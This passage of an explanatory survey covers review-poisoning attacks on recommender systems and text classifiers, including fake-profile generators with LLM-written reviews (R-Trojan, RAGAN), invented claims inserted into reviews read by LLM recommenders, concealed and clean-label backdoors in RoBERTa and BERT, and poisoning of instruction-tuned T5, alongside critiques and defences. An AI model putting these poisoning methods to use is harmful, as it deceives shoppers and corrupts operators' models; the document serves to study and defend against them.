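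The unchanged error also doesn't establish that the defended model still uses genuine reviews, because a predictor could resist fake reviews by ignoring most review text and might be just as accurate. When Tan and colleagues removed all review text, RGCL and another review-based predictor were about as accurate as before, and DeepCoNN generally improved. A copied five-star review moved NRCMA's prediction by 0.027 stars before the defence and only 0.002 after it, so the model may also have become less responsive to genuine praise. That would be a loss, since the main advantage of a review store is that new information, such as reports of a defect, can affect predictions immediately. One could test this by adding genuine new complaints to the store and checking whether the predictions fall.

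### Language models that read the store

Some newer recommenders give reviews directly to a general-purpose language model. Hou, Geng and colleagues (*ANTIDOTE*, 2026) tested two such models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, on products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. They took the product the model ranked last in each category, inserted invented claims about its features into some or all of its existing reviews, and had the model rank the products again. With GPT-5.5, the product rose 13 places when 20% of its reviews contained such claims and 40 places when all of them did. With Qwen3.5, it rose 18 and 44 places.

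This attack needs much more write access than posting a single new review does. Products in the dataset have 63 reviews on average, so altering 20% of them means editing about 13, and ordinary customers can't edit what others have written. A seller would have to post new reviews instead, which Hou and colleagues didn't test.

Their defence extracts each concrete claim from the reviews and records it only once, however many reviewers repeat it. With claims in every review, this reduced the rise from 40 places to 14 for GPT-5.5. With claims in 20% of reviews, it reduced the rise only from 13 places to 10, because the method removes repetition but doesn't check whether a claim is true. It therefore helps least against smaller attacks, which a seller could most easily afford.

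## Fake accounts with written reviews against product rankings

R-Trojan and its successor RAGAN combine the fake profiles and generated reviews described earlier. Each fake account posts several star ratings, each with a written review, and the recommender trains on both. In the most striking result, seven such accounts put a product into the top ten recommendations of 457 out of 1,378 users. The recommender had not listed it for any of them before the attack. But the dataset had fewer than 1,500 users, and most of the 457 would have seen the product ranked ninth or tenth.

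Both attacks come from largely the same researchers at the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of New South Wales. They presented R-Trojan in *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* and RAGAN in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*.

### Generator, surrogate and detector

Each attack has three parts that the attacker trains together. The *generator* produces the fake profiles by taking real customers' ratings, altering them, keeping only a handful and adding a top rating for the target item. A language model then writes a review to match each rating. R-Trojan uses GPT-2, which the researchers trained further on real reviews. RAGAN uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much stronger model from Google, and gives it pictures, descriptions and genuine reviews of similar products.

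The *surrogate* estimates how many users would see the target item. Both attacks use DeepCoNN++, a version of the text-based model DeepCoNN that also learns a set of numbers for each user and item. The *detector* classifies profiles as fake or genuine based on their ratings and text.

The attacker wants profiles that do well against both models, and so looks for the set of fakes that minimises

λ × exposure penalty + (1 − λ) × detection penalty.

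The exposure penalty covers every genuine user who has not rated the target. It compares the surrogate's score for the target with its scores for the items in that user's top ten. If the target scores 0.7, an item that scores 0.9 contributes e^0.9 − e^0.7 = 0.45. If the target's score rises to 0.8, the contribution falls to 0.23. The detection penalty is the average of ln(1 − y) over the fake profiles, where y is the detector's estimate of the probability that a profile is genuine. The logarithm falls from −0.69 to −2.30 as y rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers weight the two penalties equally by setting λ to 0.5.

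The problem has two levels because the fakes change the models used to evaluate them. At the lower level, the attacker trains the surrogate and the detector on the genuine data plus the current fakes. At the upper level, the attacker holds those two models fixed and adjusts the generator to reduce the penalties. The new fakes make both models out of date, so the attacker repeats the cycle.

The scheme follows Leg-UP, a ratings-only attack that Lin, Chen and colleagues describe in more detail in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022). Calculating exactly how a small change to the fakes would alter the trained surrogate requires a record of every training step. Leg-UP uses only the last step, which takes far less computing power. Lin and colleagues also measured how much avoiding detection weakens the attack. On a small film dataset, their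 attack reached 18% of users of a neural recommender when it was trained with the detector and 56% when it was trained without it. An outside detector caught 36% of the fakes from the first version and 46% from the second.

In the main experiments, the attacker can read all the ratings and reviews in the training data, but knows nothing about the victim model's design and never queries it. These assumptions are more realistic than those of Chiang and colleagues, whose attack needed thousands of test predictions. The attacker can add data only through a set of ordinary accounts under its control.

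### What the percentages mean in accounts and reviews

Each fake profile contains as many reviews as the average genuine user has written, so a 3% attack adds 3% to both the accounts and the reviews. The main dataset, Amazon Musical Instruments, has 1,429 users, 900 products and 10,261 reviews, or about seven reviews per user. A 3% attack therefore takes 43 accounts and about 310 reviews. Only 43 of those reviews are of the target item, and the other 270 or so are of products the attacker doesn't sell.

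The table shows how often DeepCoNN recommended the target item after training on the fakes. Without an attack, the hit ratio was zero on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Attack size | Fake accounts | Fake reviews | HR@10, R-Trojan | HR@10, RAGAN | Typical place on the list, RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical Instruments | 0.5% | 7 | 50 | 12.2% | 33.2% | 10th |
| Musical Instruments | 1% | 14 | 100 | 19.2% | 40.5% | 10th |
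| Musical Instruments | 3% | 43 | 310 | 39.9% | 56.2% | 6th |
| Automotive | 0.5% | 15 | 100 | 8.1% | 17.8% | 10th |
| Automotive | 1% | 29 | 200 | 12.3% | 21.9% | 10th |
| Automotive | 3% | 88 | 610 | 27.6% | 46.2% | 4th |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 8 | 150 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 10th |
| Yelp | 1% | 16 | 300 | 8.6% | 11.6% | 10th |
| Yelp | 3% | 48 | 900 | 20.0% | 26.0% | 10th |

The first few fake accounts had most of the effect. On Musical Instruments, an attack with seven accounts reached 65 users per account, while one with 43 accounts reached 18 per account. Yelp was harder to attack, which the researchers attributed to its larger and denser data. It has about twice as many reviews per business as the Amazon datasets have per product.

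RAGAN also worked when the attacker saw only half of the records. With 43 accounts, its hit ratio fell from 56.2% to 52.1% on Musical Instruments and from 26.0% to 23.8% on Yelp. Both figures are still well above what R-Trojan achieved with all the data.

These results do not imply that seven accounts could reach a third of Amazon's customers. *IndirectAD* points out that 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts, so even a 0.5% attack would take 5,000. It is an open question whether success on a large site depends on the ratio of fake to genuine reviews of the target or the ratio of fake to genuine users. In the first case, a few dozen accounts might be enough on a site of any size. In the second, a seller would be unlikely to succeed. The results for ratings-only attacks on larger datasets are discouraging for the seller. In one *IndirectAD* test, on Amazon book data with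 an attack size of 0.1%, the target reached the top 20 of 1.1% of users, while the closest rival attack reached none.

### Tenth place

The last column of the table is NDCG@10 divided by HR@10, which gives the average credit among users who had the item on their list. For RAGAN with seven accounts on Musical Instruments, this is 0.0972 ÷ 0.3316 = 0.293. Tenth place earns 0.289 and ninth place 0.301, so more than 80% of these users must have had the item in one of those two places. If the shop had shown eight recommendations instead of ten, no more than about 5% of users would have seen the product.

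With 43 accounts, the average credit rises to 0.359, about the credit for sixth place, although a mixture of higher and lower places could give the same average. R-Trojan's item stayed near tenth place at every attack size on this dataset, and so did RAGAN's on Yelp.

The item is in the same position for an oddly large number of users, possibly because DeepCoNN gives most users much the same list. If so, moving the item past one or two competitors would put it in tenth place for hundreds of users at once, and a slightly weaker attack would have left it outside the top ten for almost everyone. The pattern is specific to the text-reading models at small attack sizes. On the three ratings-only recommenders the researchers also attacked, the same 43 accounts typically put the item in second or third place.

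### Training data or review store

Fake reviews could affect DeepCoNN both during training and afterwards, because it reads the review store. Neither paper separates the two effects. An experiment could separate them by deleting the fake reviews from the store after training, or by adding them to the store of a model trained without them.

With the answer, an operator who finds the fakes would know whether deleting them is enough or the model also needs retraining. The store could account for much of the effect, since a single review added after training moved DeepCoNN's predictions in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. But they tuned that review against DeepCoNN itself, whereas RAGAN never tunes its reviews against the model it attacks.

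DeepCoNN is also an easy test of whether the attack transfers to an unfamiliar model, because the surrogate is a modified DeepCoNN and processes text in the same way. When the researchers attacked DeepCoNN++, which has the same design as the surrogate, 43 RAGAN accounts reached 74% of users. With seven accounts, the advantage almost disappeared, at 37.5% against 33.2%. Neither paper tests an attack on a very different text-reading model, such as a language model or one that weights reviews instead of keeping the strongest response.

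### How text can matter to a model that never reads it

The ratings-only victims were WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, NCF, which adds a neural network to it, and LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items. None of them sees a word of the reviews. They don't see the stars either, because the researchers reduced every rating to "this user reviewed this item". If someone had replaced all 310 fake reviews with blank text just before training, the results would have been the same. Yet the attacks with text did best:

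| Victim | Random attack | Best older attack | R-Trojan | RAGAN without sample reviews | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 26.5% | 48.0% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| NCF | 14.9% | 27.1% | 33.8% | 35.3% | 42.1% |
| LightGCN | 6.0% | 15.1% | 18.6% | 19.7% | 25.7% |

These are hit ratios on Musical Instruments with 43 fake accounts. For the fifth column, Gemini wrote the reviews without genuine ones to imitate.

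Text can only have helped by changing which products the fake accounts reviewed. The surrogate processes the fake reviews, and its feedback adjusts the generator, which then keeps different items in the profiles. Suppose that reviews of a guitar stand and of a tuner praise similar things. The surrogate might learn from them that the same people would want both products, even if hardly anyone in the data has bought both. The generator could then pair the two in its fake profiles, and that pairing would influence even a recommender that doesn't use text.

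The improvement from sample reviews, such as from 55.8% to 63.1% on WRMF, fits this explanation. However, neither paper runs the obvious comparison, the same attack with a surrogate that sees only ratings. The RAGAN paper omits this test on the grounds that the earlier work had already shown the value of text. But the R-Trojan paper compares complete attacks that differ in several ways. For example, R-Trojan starts from customers who have reviewed many products, including some similar to the target, while Leg-UP picks its starting profiles at random. R-Trojan's choice could help even without text, for the same reason the segmented attack works.

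Another of the researchers' tests shows how much the starting profiles contribute. They set λ to zero, so that RAGAN ignored the surrogate and tried only to fool the detector. It still reached 46.7% of WRMF's users, about as many as the best older attacks. On DeepCoNN it reached 30.2%, more than half of the full attack's 56.2%. (On Yelp the drop was much larger, from 26.0% to 8.5%.)

Review text may also tell the surrogate little about what people like. Sachdeva and McAuley tested rating predictors on seven datasets filtered to exclude users and items with few reviews. The best predictor that used text had a mean squared error at most about 2% lower than that of matrix factorisation, which uses ratings alone. They measured predicted ratings, not rankings, so text could still benefit the attacker more than this, but the result makes the choice of starting profiles a serious rival explanation.

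### The missing starting point

For the ratings-only victims, neither paper reports how often the target appeared without an attack. The random attack is an uncertain stand-in for that baseline, because it is unclear whether its 26.5% on WRMF is an effect of the fakes or the product's starting level.

Other studies suggest that random attacks do very little. *RecAD* (2023), a software library for comparing attacks under the same conditions, includes runs with no attacker. The random attack was no better than no attack on any of its three datasets, and on Yelp the target's hit ratio was 0.8% with the random attack and 1.1% without it. If random attacks also do very little here, RAGAN raised the hit ratio on WRMF from roughly 26% to 63%, which is a large increase, though not from zero as on DeepCoNN.

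The target product was also unusually popular, so a recommender like WRMF might well have suggested it to many people without the attack. Almost every hit ratio that the RAGAN paper gives for Musical Instruments corresponds to a whole number of users out of 1,378. For example, 0.3316 is 457 ÷ 1,378 and 0.5624 is 775 ÷ 1,378. Averaging over several target items or runs would not normally produce this pattern, so the results probably come from one product and one run. The papers count only users who have not rated the target, which implies that the other 51 users had rated it. The average product in the dataset has 11 reviews. However, DeepCoNN++ also learns numbers for each item, and it recommended this one to nobody before the attack. A run of WRMF on clean data would have shown how often it already recommended the product.

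If there was only one target, the comparison between attacks is also less reliable. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which improves on ratings-only attacks, averages its results over ten runs with different target items. Before any attack, LightGCN's hit ratio on film data was 4.2% and varied by 0.7 percentage points between runs. RAGAN's lead over R-Trojan on DeepCoNN with seven accounts, 33% against 12%, looks too large to be chance, though it might be smaller for another product. RAGAN's lead of six or seven points over the version without sample reviews is less certain.

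The same study also tested larger datasets. With an attack size of 1%, the best attack raised LightGCN's hit ratio from 4.2% to 6.6% on the film data, using about 60 fake accounts. On Gowalla, a service where people record the places they visit, about 130 fake accounts raised the ratio from 1.0% to 2.1%. A hit here means that any of five target items appears in a user's top 20, which is easier to achieve than a hit in the RAGAN experiments.

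The Musical Instruments data are also unrepresentative of a shop, because they come from a version of the Amazon collection that keeps only users and products with at least five reviews. In Sachdeva and McAuley's data for Amazon's video service, this filter left 37,000 of 583,000 reviews and 1,600 of 24,000 titles. It discards little-known products, whose sellers have the most reason to buy reviews. The earlier sections suggest that such products are easier to promote. The experiments may therefore overstate how many of a large shop's users an attack would reach, while understating how easily a few accounts could change an obscure product's ranking.

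### Whether anyone would notice

The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that their fakes are hard to detect. The first is a set of plots in which the fake profiles are scattered among the genuine ones. The plots measure similarity with the attack's own detector, which the generator was trained to fool. Successful training would therefore produce this overlap even if an independent detector could separate the fake accounts from the genuine ones.

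The researchers argue that existing detectors are inadequate because they look mainly at ratings. They could still have run one on the ratings half of each profile, as Lin and colleagues did for Leg-UP. Even if it had missed the fakes, that would have proved little on data this sparse, because an account with seven reviews doesn't show much behaviour to judge. On the same Automotive dataset, the outside detector Lin and colleagues used struggled to find the fakes from almost every attack they tried, including crude ones, although it caught most of them on denser film data.

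The other evidence is that RAGAN's reviews have lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, which the researchers take as a sign that they are closer to natural language. But *MAGE* (2023), a study of methods for detecting machine-written text, reports that such text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. Detectors learn to treat low perplexity as a warning sign, so a very low score could make a review easier to catch. Perplexity is not a reliable way to catch fake reviews, however. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine text had an average perplexity of 30 and human text 40, yet a detector based on a ratio of perplexities was right only 50.3% of the time.

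Better evidence on the text comes from people who were not involved in the attack. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell genuine product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did equally badly or worse. People were more suspicious of positive reviews than of negative ones, which slightly favours a seller who attacks a rival over one who promotes a product. RAGAN's reviews would probably pass as genuine if a moderator read them one at a time.

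A shop can still check the accounts behind the reviews. On Musical Instruments, 43 of them give the same product five stars, and the shop can see when they registered, where they logged in and what they bought. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites now need trustworthy purchase verification, because they can no longer tell from the text who is genuine. Verification would make this attack much more expensive than ordinary brokered reviews. To get 43 verified reviews through brokers, a seller refunds 43 purchases of their own product. To copy RAGAN's profiles, they would also have to pay for about 270 purchases from other sellers, or find reviewers whose real shopping histories fit.

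## Sentiment classifiers taught to favour a name

In the kettle example, thirty fake reviews gave a brand name a positive weight in a word-counting classifier. Neural classifiers can acquire the same bias. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added fifty sentences to a training set of about 67,000 examples. The classifier trained on this set labelled all 100 complaints about a James Bond film positive, and its accuracy on other sentences barely changed.

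The fifty sentences were insults labelled as praise, which a paid reviewer has little reason to post. Later experiments suggest that ordinary praise containing a name poisons a classifier less effectively, especially when the reviews are long.

### Fifty sentences about a James Bond film

Wallace and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their training data, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, had 67,439 examples by their count. Most are fragments of longer sentences, and only about 6,900 are whole. Fifty poison examples are therefore equivalent to 0.07% of the training set, or 0.7% of its whole sentences.

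Three phrases served as triggers: "James Bond: No Time to Die", "Empirical Methods in NLP" (the name of a conference) and "this talentless actor". Each test used 100 negative sentences with the main noun phrase replaced by the trigger, so that "This movie is boring" became "James Bond: No Time to Die is boring". The success rate is the share of these 100 sentences that the poisoned classifier labels positive.

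The simplest attack used fifty negative sentences that contained the trigger phrase and were labelled positive. It had a success rate of 100% for all three phrases, even the insulting "this talentless actor". In the concealed version, a program replaced words in the poisoned examples until none of the trigger phrase was left. Fifty of these examples still gave a success rate of 49% for the Bond film, and the rate varied between phrases.

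In every experiment, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, whether or not the poisoned examples contained the phrase. On the standard validation set of 872 sentences, that is a difference of one sentence.

The attack could greatly distort a user's results. Suppose an analyst runs the classifier on 1,000 posts about the film, 600 of them negative. If the attack succeeds 49% of the time and the classifier makes no other mistakes, it labels 294 of the negative posts as positive, and the analyst reports that 69% of the posts are positive instead of 40%.

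The number of poison examples an attacker needs depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 on the sentiment classifier. They needed just over 30 examples containing the German for "iced coffee" to make a translation model turn the phrase into "hot coffee" every time. Examples without the full phrase had little effect until there were more than 50, and with 150 of them the attack worked a little over 40% of the time. A text generator began to write negative sentences about the iPhone only after at least 50 examples that named it.

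Two features of the sentiment test make the attack easier. The Treebank dates from 2013 and the film from 2021, so no genuine example could contain the full title and weaken the poison's effect. The sentences are also short, averaging about 19 words, so a six-word title makes up a good part of any sentence that contains it.

### Why poison without the name can work

In the word-counting classifier, a review that doesn't contain the brand name can change the name's weight only very slightly, through the class totals. A neural network processes all words with the same set of weights, so training it on one sentence changes its scores for other sentences, including some that share no words with the first.

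To build the concealed attack, Wallace and colleagues estimated how one training step on a candidate sentence would change the classifier's response to complaints about the target film. They kept the word changes that made the response more positive. Because they didn't assume access to the real classifier's weights, they used several surrogate models with the same design, then tested the poison on newly trained classifiers.

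How closely the classifier's internal representation of the poison examples resembles that of sentences about the film explains at most part of why the poison works. Before the poisoning, many of the poison examples were further from the film sentences in that representation than ordinary training sentences were.

More recently, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect in language models trained from scratch. In *Winter Soldier*, they taught models to give a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training text. Poison made up less than 0.005% of that text, and the models did no worse on standard benchmarks. The secret was meant to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data.

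This kind of poison would be hard to get through a review site because the concealed sentences often contain garbled English, and a moderator might well remove them.

### Ordinary praise is a weaker poison

In the kettle example, correct and false labels gave the brand name exactly the same weight. This doesn't hold for neural classifiers, because they learn from their errors. With the usual training method, the push that one example gives to the classifier's score is

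push = label − predicted probability of "positive",

where the label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. If the classifier already gives a glowing five-star review a 98% probability of being positive, the push is only 0.02. A scathing review with five stars might have a predicted probability of 2%, for a push of 0.98, or 49 times as much. In the glowing review, words such as "wonderful" already account for the label, which leaves little for the classifier to learn from the name.

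Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, measured how well correct-label poison works. They added triggers to 2% of the training texts without changing any labels. This came to 450 reviews in IMDB, a set of long film reviews, and 138 sentences in SST-2, the whole-sentence version of the Stanford data. In one condition they picked the texts at random from those with the label they wanted. In the other they picked the texts whose labels a surrogate model found least plausible, where the push is largest. These are the success rates against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018:

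| Trigger | IMDB, random texts | IMDB, chosen texts | SST-2, random texts | SST-2, chosen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase or sentence | 10% | 62% | 76% | 74% |
| Inserted word | 7% | 94% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Biblical style | 82% | 99% | 28% | 31% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 41% | 95% | 36% | 55% |

Clean accuracy in these tests mostly stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. The largest drop was on IMDB, from 93.0% to 90.6%.

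The triggers in the first two rows are the closest match to a brand name in a paid review. With randomly chosen texts, they worked well on SST-2 but hardly at all on IMDB, where the average review has 234 words. Length is a plausible explanation, because a single name is a small part of a text that long, while the biblical style runs through the whole text and shows the opposite pattern. However, the two datasets also differ in other ways.

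Across all 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, choosing the texts rather than picking them at random raised the average success rate from 42% to 68%. Some of this gain isn't real, because the average for random selection includes one run in which a RoBERTa classifier evidently learned nothing about sentiment. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 49.9% and its attack success rate was zero, which lowers the average but is little evidence about the attack.

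An earlier correct-label attack spreads the trigger over many common words. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, altered 1% of the SST-2 training sentences, about 69, so that certain ordinary words occurred more often in positive sentences. The attack's success rate was 62.8% when the attacker could read the whole training set and 32.3% when the attacker knew only the altered sentences. To exploit the bias, the attacker must also work those words into the text that the classifier later scores. Someone trying to get a phishing email past a filter can do this, but a kettle maker cannot reword its customers' complaints.

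### Praise for waitresses, labelled negative

According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), the earliest attacks on language models used particular words or characters as triggers, but a model that can process complex meaning can also learn to respond to concepts. Chan, Tay and colleagues tried this with Yelp reviews in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020). They wanted classifiers to treat praise as criticism if it concerned Asian people or women, and they used the word "waitress" to stand for women.

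Their generator compressed a positive review into a list of numbers, shifted the numbers towards those of reviews containing "Asian" or "waitress", and turned the result back into text. They labelled these altered reviews negative and added them to the training data. Three classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa, learned to call such reviews negative when as little as 1% of the training samples were poisoned. When the poisoned share was below about 0.2% for "Asian" or 0.05% for "waitress", the classifiers called under 10% of the altered positive reviews negative, about the same as without an attack. On reviews without the trigger, the poisoned classifiers were about as accurate as unpoisoned ones.

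Chan and colleagues tested the classifiers on positive reviews rewritten with the same generator. As Wallace and colleagues point out, this backdoor responds to text that the attacker has altered. Human judges found only 61% of the "waitress" texts and 29% of the "Asian" texts natural, compared with 96% of the originals, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the generator's style as well as the concept. Testing them on unaltered reviews that praise a waitress would distinguish the effect of the style from that of the concept, and would also show whether real restaurants could lose out.

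### What a star rating lets a reviewer do

The attacks assume different kinds of access:

| Attack | Change to the training data | Labels | Knowledge needed | Must the attacker alter later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, with the phrase | Adds 50 sentences | False | None of the model | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, without the phrase | Adds 50 sentences | Chosen by the attacker | The model's design and something about the data | No |
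| Chan and colleagues | Rewrites positive reviews and relabels them | False | The training reviews | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Edits 1% of the sentences | Correct | The training sentences, or only the edited ones | Yes |
| Kirci and Gursoy, chosen texts | Edits 2% of the texts | Correct | The training texts | Yes, in the tests |

Reviewers control the text and stars of only their own reviews. If the operator turns stars into labels, that is enough access for the first attack in the table. Someone who posts praise with one star is mislabelling text, as Chan and colleagues did. Recent work on language models often assumes the same control over labels. For example, the attacker in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) cannot access the model but contributes 3% of the training examples, with changed labels.

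The operator can easily take this control away by having annotators label the texts by hand. They will mark a scathing five-star review negative, making it an accurate training example. Checking texts against stars automatically is cheaper, but it would also flag sarcastic reviews and those by customers who misread the scale.

Ordinary paid praise passes both checks. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Kirci and Gursoy tested this exact case, where newly written praise names a real product that genuine customers later name in complaints. The closest results, those for randomly chosen texts, suggest that paid praise could bias a classifier of short comments, but that the same share of it might have little effect on a classifier of long reviews.

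### Defences and their costs

If the operator suspects a particular name, a text search will find every poison example that contains it. Wallace and colleagues therefore designed their defences mainly for the concealed version. The last row of the table shows a separate defence by Gupta and colleagues, which they tested against their own attack with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Defence | What the operator must know | Benefit | Cost |
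|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Nothing about the attack | A lower success rate | Some accuracy |
| Inspect the sentences with the highest perplexity | Nothing about the attack | Finds 18 of 50 poison examples | Reading 622 sentences |
| Inspect the sentences most similar to the misclassified ones | The trigger phrase | Finds 42 of 50 poison examples | Reading 1,555 sentences |
| Delete words that occur mostly with one label | Nothing about the attack | Cuts the success rate from 66.2% to 56.7% | 0.9 points of accuracy |

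Stopping training early helps because the classifier learns ordinary sentiment faster than it learns the trigger. Most training examples teach it that "boring" is negative, while only fifty contradict this for the Bond film. But an operator who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success rate, so has no good way to decide when to stop.

Perplexity is a weak filter here. Reading 622 sentences at random would turn up four or five of the poison examples, and ranking by perplexity finds about four times as many. The ranking is limited because many genuine reviewers write complicated sentences that a language model also predicts poorly. The filter would be even less useful against fluent fake reviews.

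Ranking by similarity works better, but the operator must already know which name to investigate. Reading 1,555 short sentences takes a few hours, but they are 22% of the whole sentences, and the same share of Trustpilot's 398 million reviews would be about 89 million.

The word-deletion defence measures how unevenly a word occurs across the labels:

z = (p − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n).

Here n is the number of training texts that contain the word, p is the share of those texts that are positive, and p₀ is the share of all training texts that are positive. The operator repeats the calculation for negative texts. Gupta and colleagues delete every word with a z above 3. After the kettle attack, 40 of the 50 reviews that name the brand are positive, compared with 1,030 of all 2,030 reviews. This gives a z of about 4.1, so the defence would delete the brand name and remove the bias.

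It would do the same to a brand that earned its 40 positive reviews honestly. This hardly matters for a sentiment classifier, because a complaint is negative however popular the brand is. Losing words such as "excellent" and "awful" does more harm, and probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

### Tracing a prediction back to the poison

An operator who finds one suspicious prediction can also ask which training examples caused it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, save copies of the model at several points during training. For each copy, they calculate the direction in which a training example would push the model's weights, and the direction that would strengthen the suspicious prediction. The example's influence is

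influence = sum over the saved copies of (learning rate ÷ batch size) × cosine similarity of the two directions.

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Older methods also counted the strength of the push, which hid the poison. Once the classifier has learned a poison example's false label, the difference between label and prediction is almost zero, so these methods rated the example as unimportant. The cosine avoids this problem because it uses only the direction.

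An operator can look for poisoned training examples without knowing the trigger. A poisoned prediction depends heavily on a small group of training examples, while most predictions depend a little on many. Hammoudeh and Lowd rank predictions by how unusual their most influential examples are, then remove the ones behind the top-ranked prediction and retrain the model.

They tested the method on the attack by Wallace and colleagues, with 50 poison examples and 67,349 clean ones. (Wallace and colleagues give 67,439, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped.) The ranking was nearly perfect at finding the attacked text. Depending on the version, the clean-up removed 99.6% or 99.9% of the poison and 0.02% or 0.03% of the clean data (13 to 20 examples). Accuracy on clean data rose from 94.2% to 94.3% or 94.4%.

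The attack's success rate on the texts Hammoudeh and Lowd analysed fell from 97.9% to zero, but their procedure guarantees this result because it keeps removing data until the prediction changes. The small loss of clean data is better evidence that the method works. The 97.9% is also not comparable with the 49% that Wallace and colleagues reported, because Hammoudeh and Lowd treated each attack as aimed at a single text.

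The method can fail if there are very few poison examples, if they make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, or if they are no more influential than clean ones. In a test on images, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that it lost little of its accuracy against an attacker who tried to make the poison look less influential. Paid praise with correct labels could be harder to catch, because fifty honest customers who praise a new kettle would also form a small, influential group, and the method can't detect whether a reviewer ever owned the kettle.

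Work on newer models gives further reason not to rely on filtering text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) filtered references to a person, country or religion out of poisoned data, then trained language models, including GPT-4.1, on what remained. The models still came to favour that subject, and none of eleven defences applied to the data reliably prevented this, even when another model had reworded every response. It is not yet known why the attack works. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which a seller of fake reviews could not arrange, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell.

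Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the finished model as well as the data. This takes little effort for a sentiment classifier. The operator can put different brand names into the same hundred complaints and compare the scores, much as Wallace and colleagues did to measure their attack. A name that makes the classifier score complaints as praise would stand out whether or not the poisoned data contained it, as long as the operator thinks to test that name.

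## Poisoned reviews in the training of language models

A company can sort customer comments by asking a general-purpose language model which ones are positive, instead of training a sentiment classifier. The same model may also screen for abuse and summarise complaints, so poison in its training data could affect several tasks at once. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 mislabelled examples to make a model misjudge about 93% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. The texts came from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data.

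*Instruction tuning* continues a language model's training on many tasks, each written as an instruction, an input and the right answer. The model learns to follow instructions, even for tasks it has never seen. Reviews suit this format because their star ratings can serve as the answers. Wan and colleagues used tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection whose compilers encourage anyone to contribute. Those tasks included Yelp reviews and two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2.

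Fake reviews can also mislead a chatbot that retrieves them from a database, without changing the model itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that plants a very small number of entries in the database a language model searches and requires no training. An operator can often tell whether a bias comes from the database or from training by asking the same question with search switched off. If the bias remains, it came from training.

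### James Bond in thirteen unfamiliar tasks

Wan and colleagues trained versions of Google's language model T5 with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half on sentiment and half on toxicity (insults, threats and similar abuse). They poisoned the three review datasets and two collections of online comments. A dose of 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of all the training data, with 20 in each poisoned dataset.

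The researchers did not write new reviews. They took existing texts, replaced people's names with "James Bond", and ranked the results:

score = N(mentions of the name) − N(predicted probability of "positive").

N rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The attacker cannot see the target model, so the probability comes from a surrogate model. Suppose the candidates mention Bond between one and three times and have probabilities from 0.22 to 0.92. A puzzled review with three mentions and a probability of 0.22 scores 1 − 0 = 1, while plain praise with one mention and a probability of 0.92 scores 0 − 1 = −1.

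The ranking favours texts that give the classifier a large "push", as described in the previous section. Repeating the name increases the push in a simple word-counting classifier. The researchers made false-label poison by labelling scathing texts as positive. For correct-label poison, they searched only among positive texts and removed the mislabelled ones by hand, which often left lukewarm praise.

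The thirteen test tasks covered product reviews, food reviews, tweets and several kinds of abuse. The researchers inserted Bond's name into negative texts and counted how often the model called them positive or harmless. With 100 false-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 92.8%. With correct-label examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400. Correct-label poison needed at least 100 examples to work well. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change in the false-label tests.

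Correct labels therefore weakened the attack without stopping it, and they would survive relabelling by hand. But a typical paid review is enthusiastic and might name the product once, so it would come near the bottom of the ranking. Wan and colleagues compared their choice with a random one only for false-label poison, again with 100 examples:

| How they chose the poison | Error rate, four sentiment tasks | Error rate, nine toxicity tasks |
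|---|---|---|
| By the ranking | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| At random | 83.8% | 37.7% |

Someone who cared only about product reviews would have done better with randomly chosen complaints. The ranking helped with toxicity detection, where the texts are more varied. (Both figures in the first row are well below 92.8%. Results varied between training runs, which may explain some of the gap.)

The experiment shows that poison spreads to new tasks of both kinds, but because two of the poisoned datasets were about toxicity, it does not show that fake reviews alone would make a model overlook threats. Testing that would require a run with poison only in the reviews.

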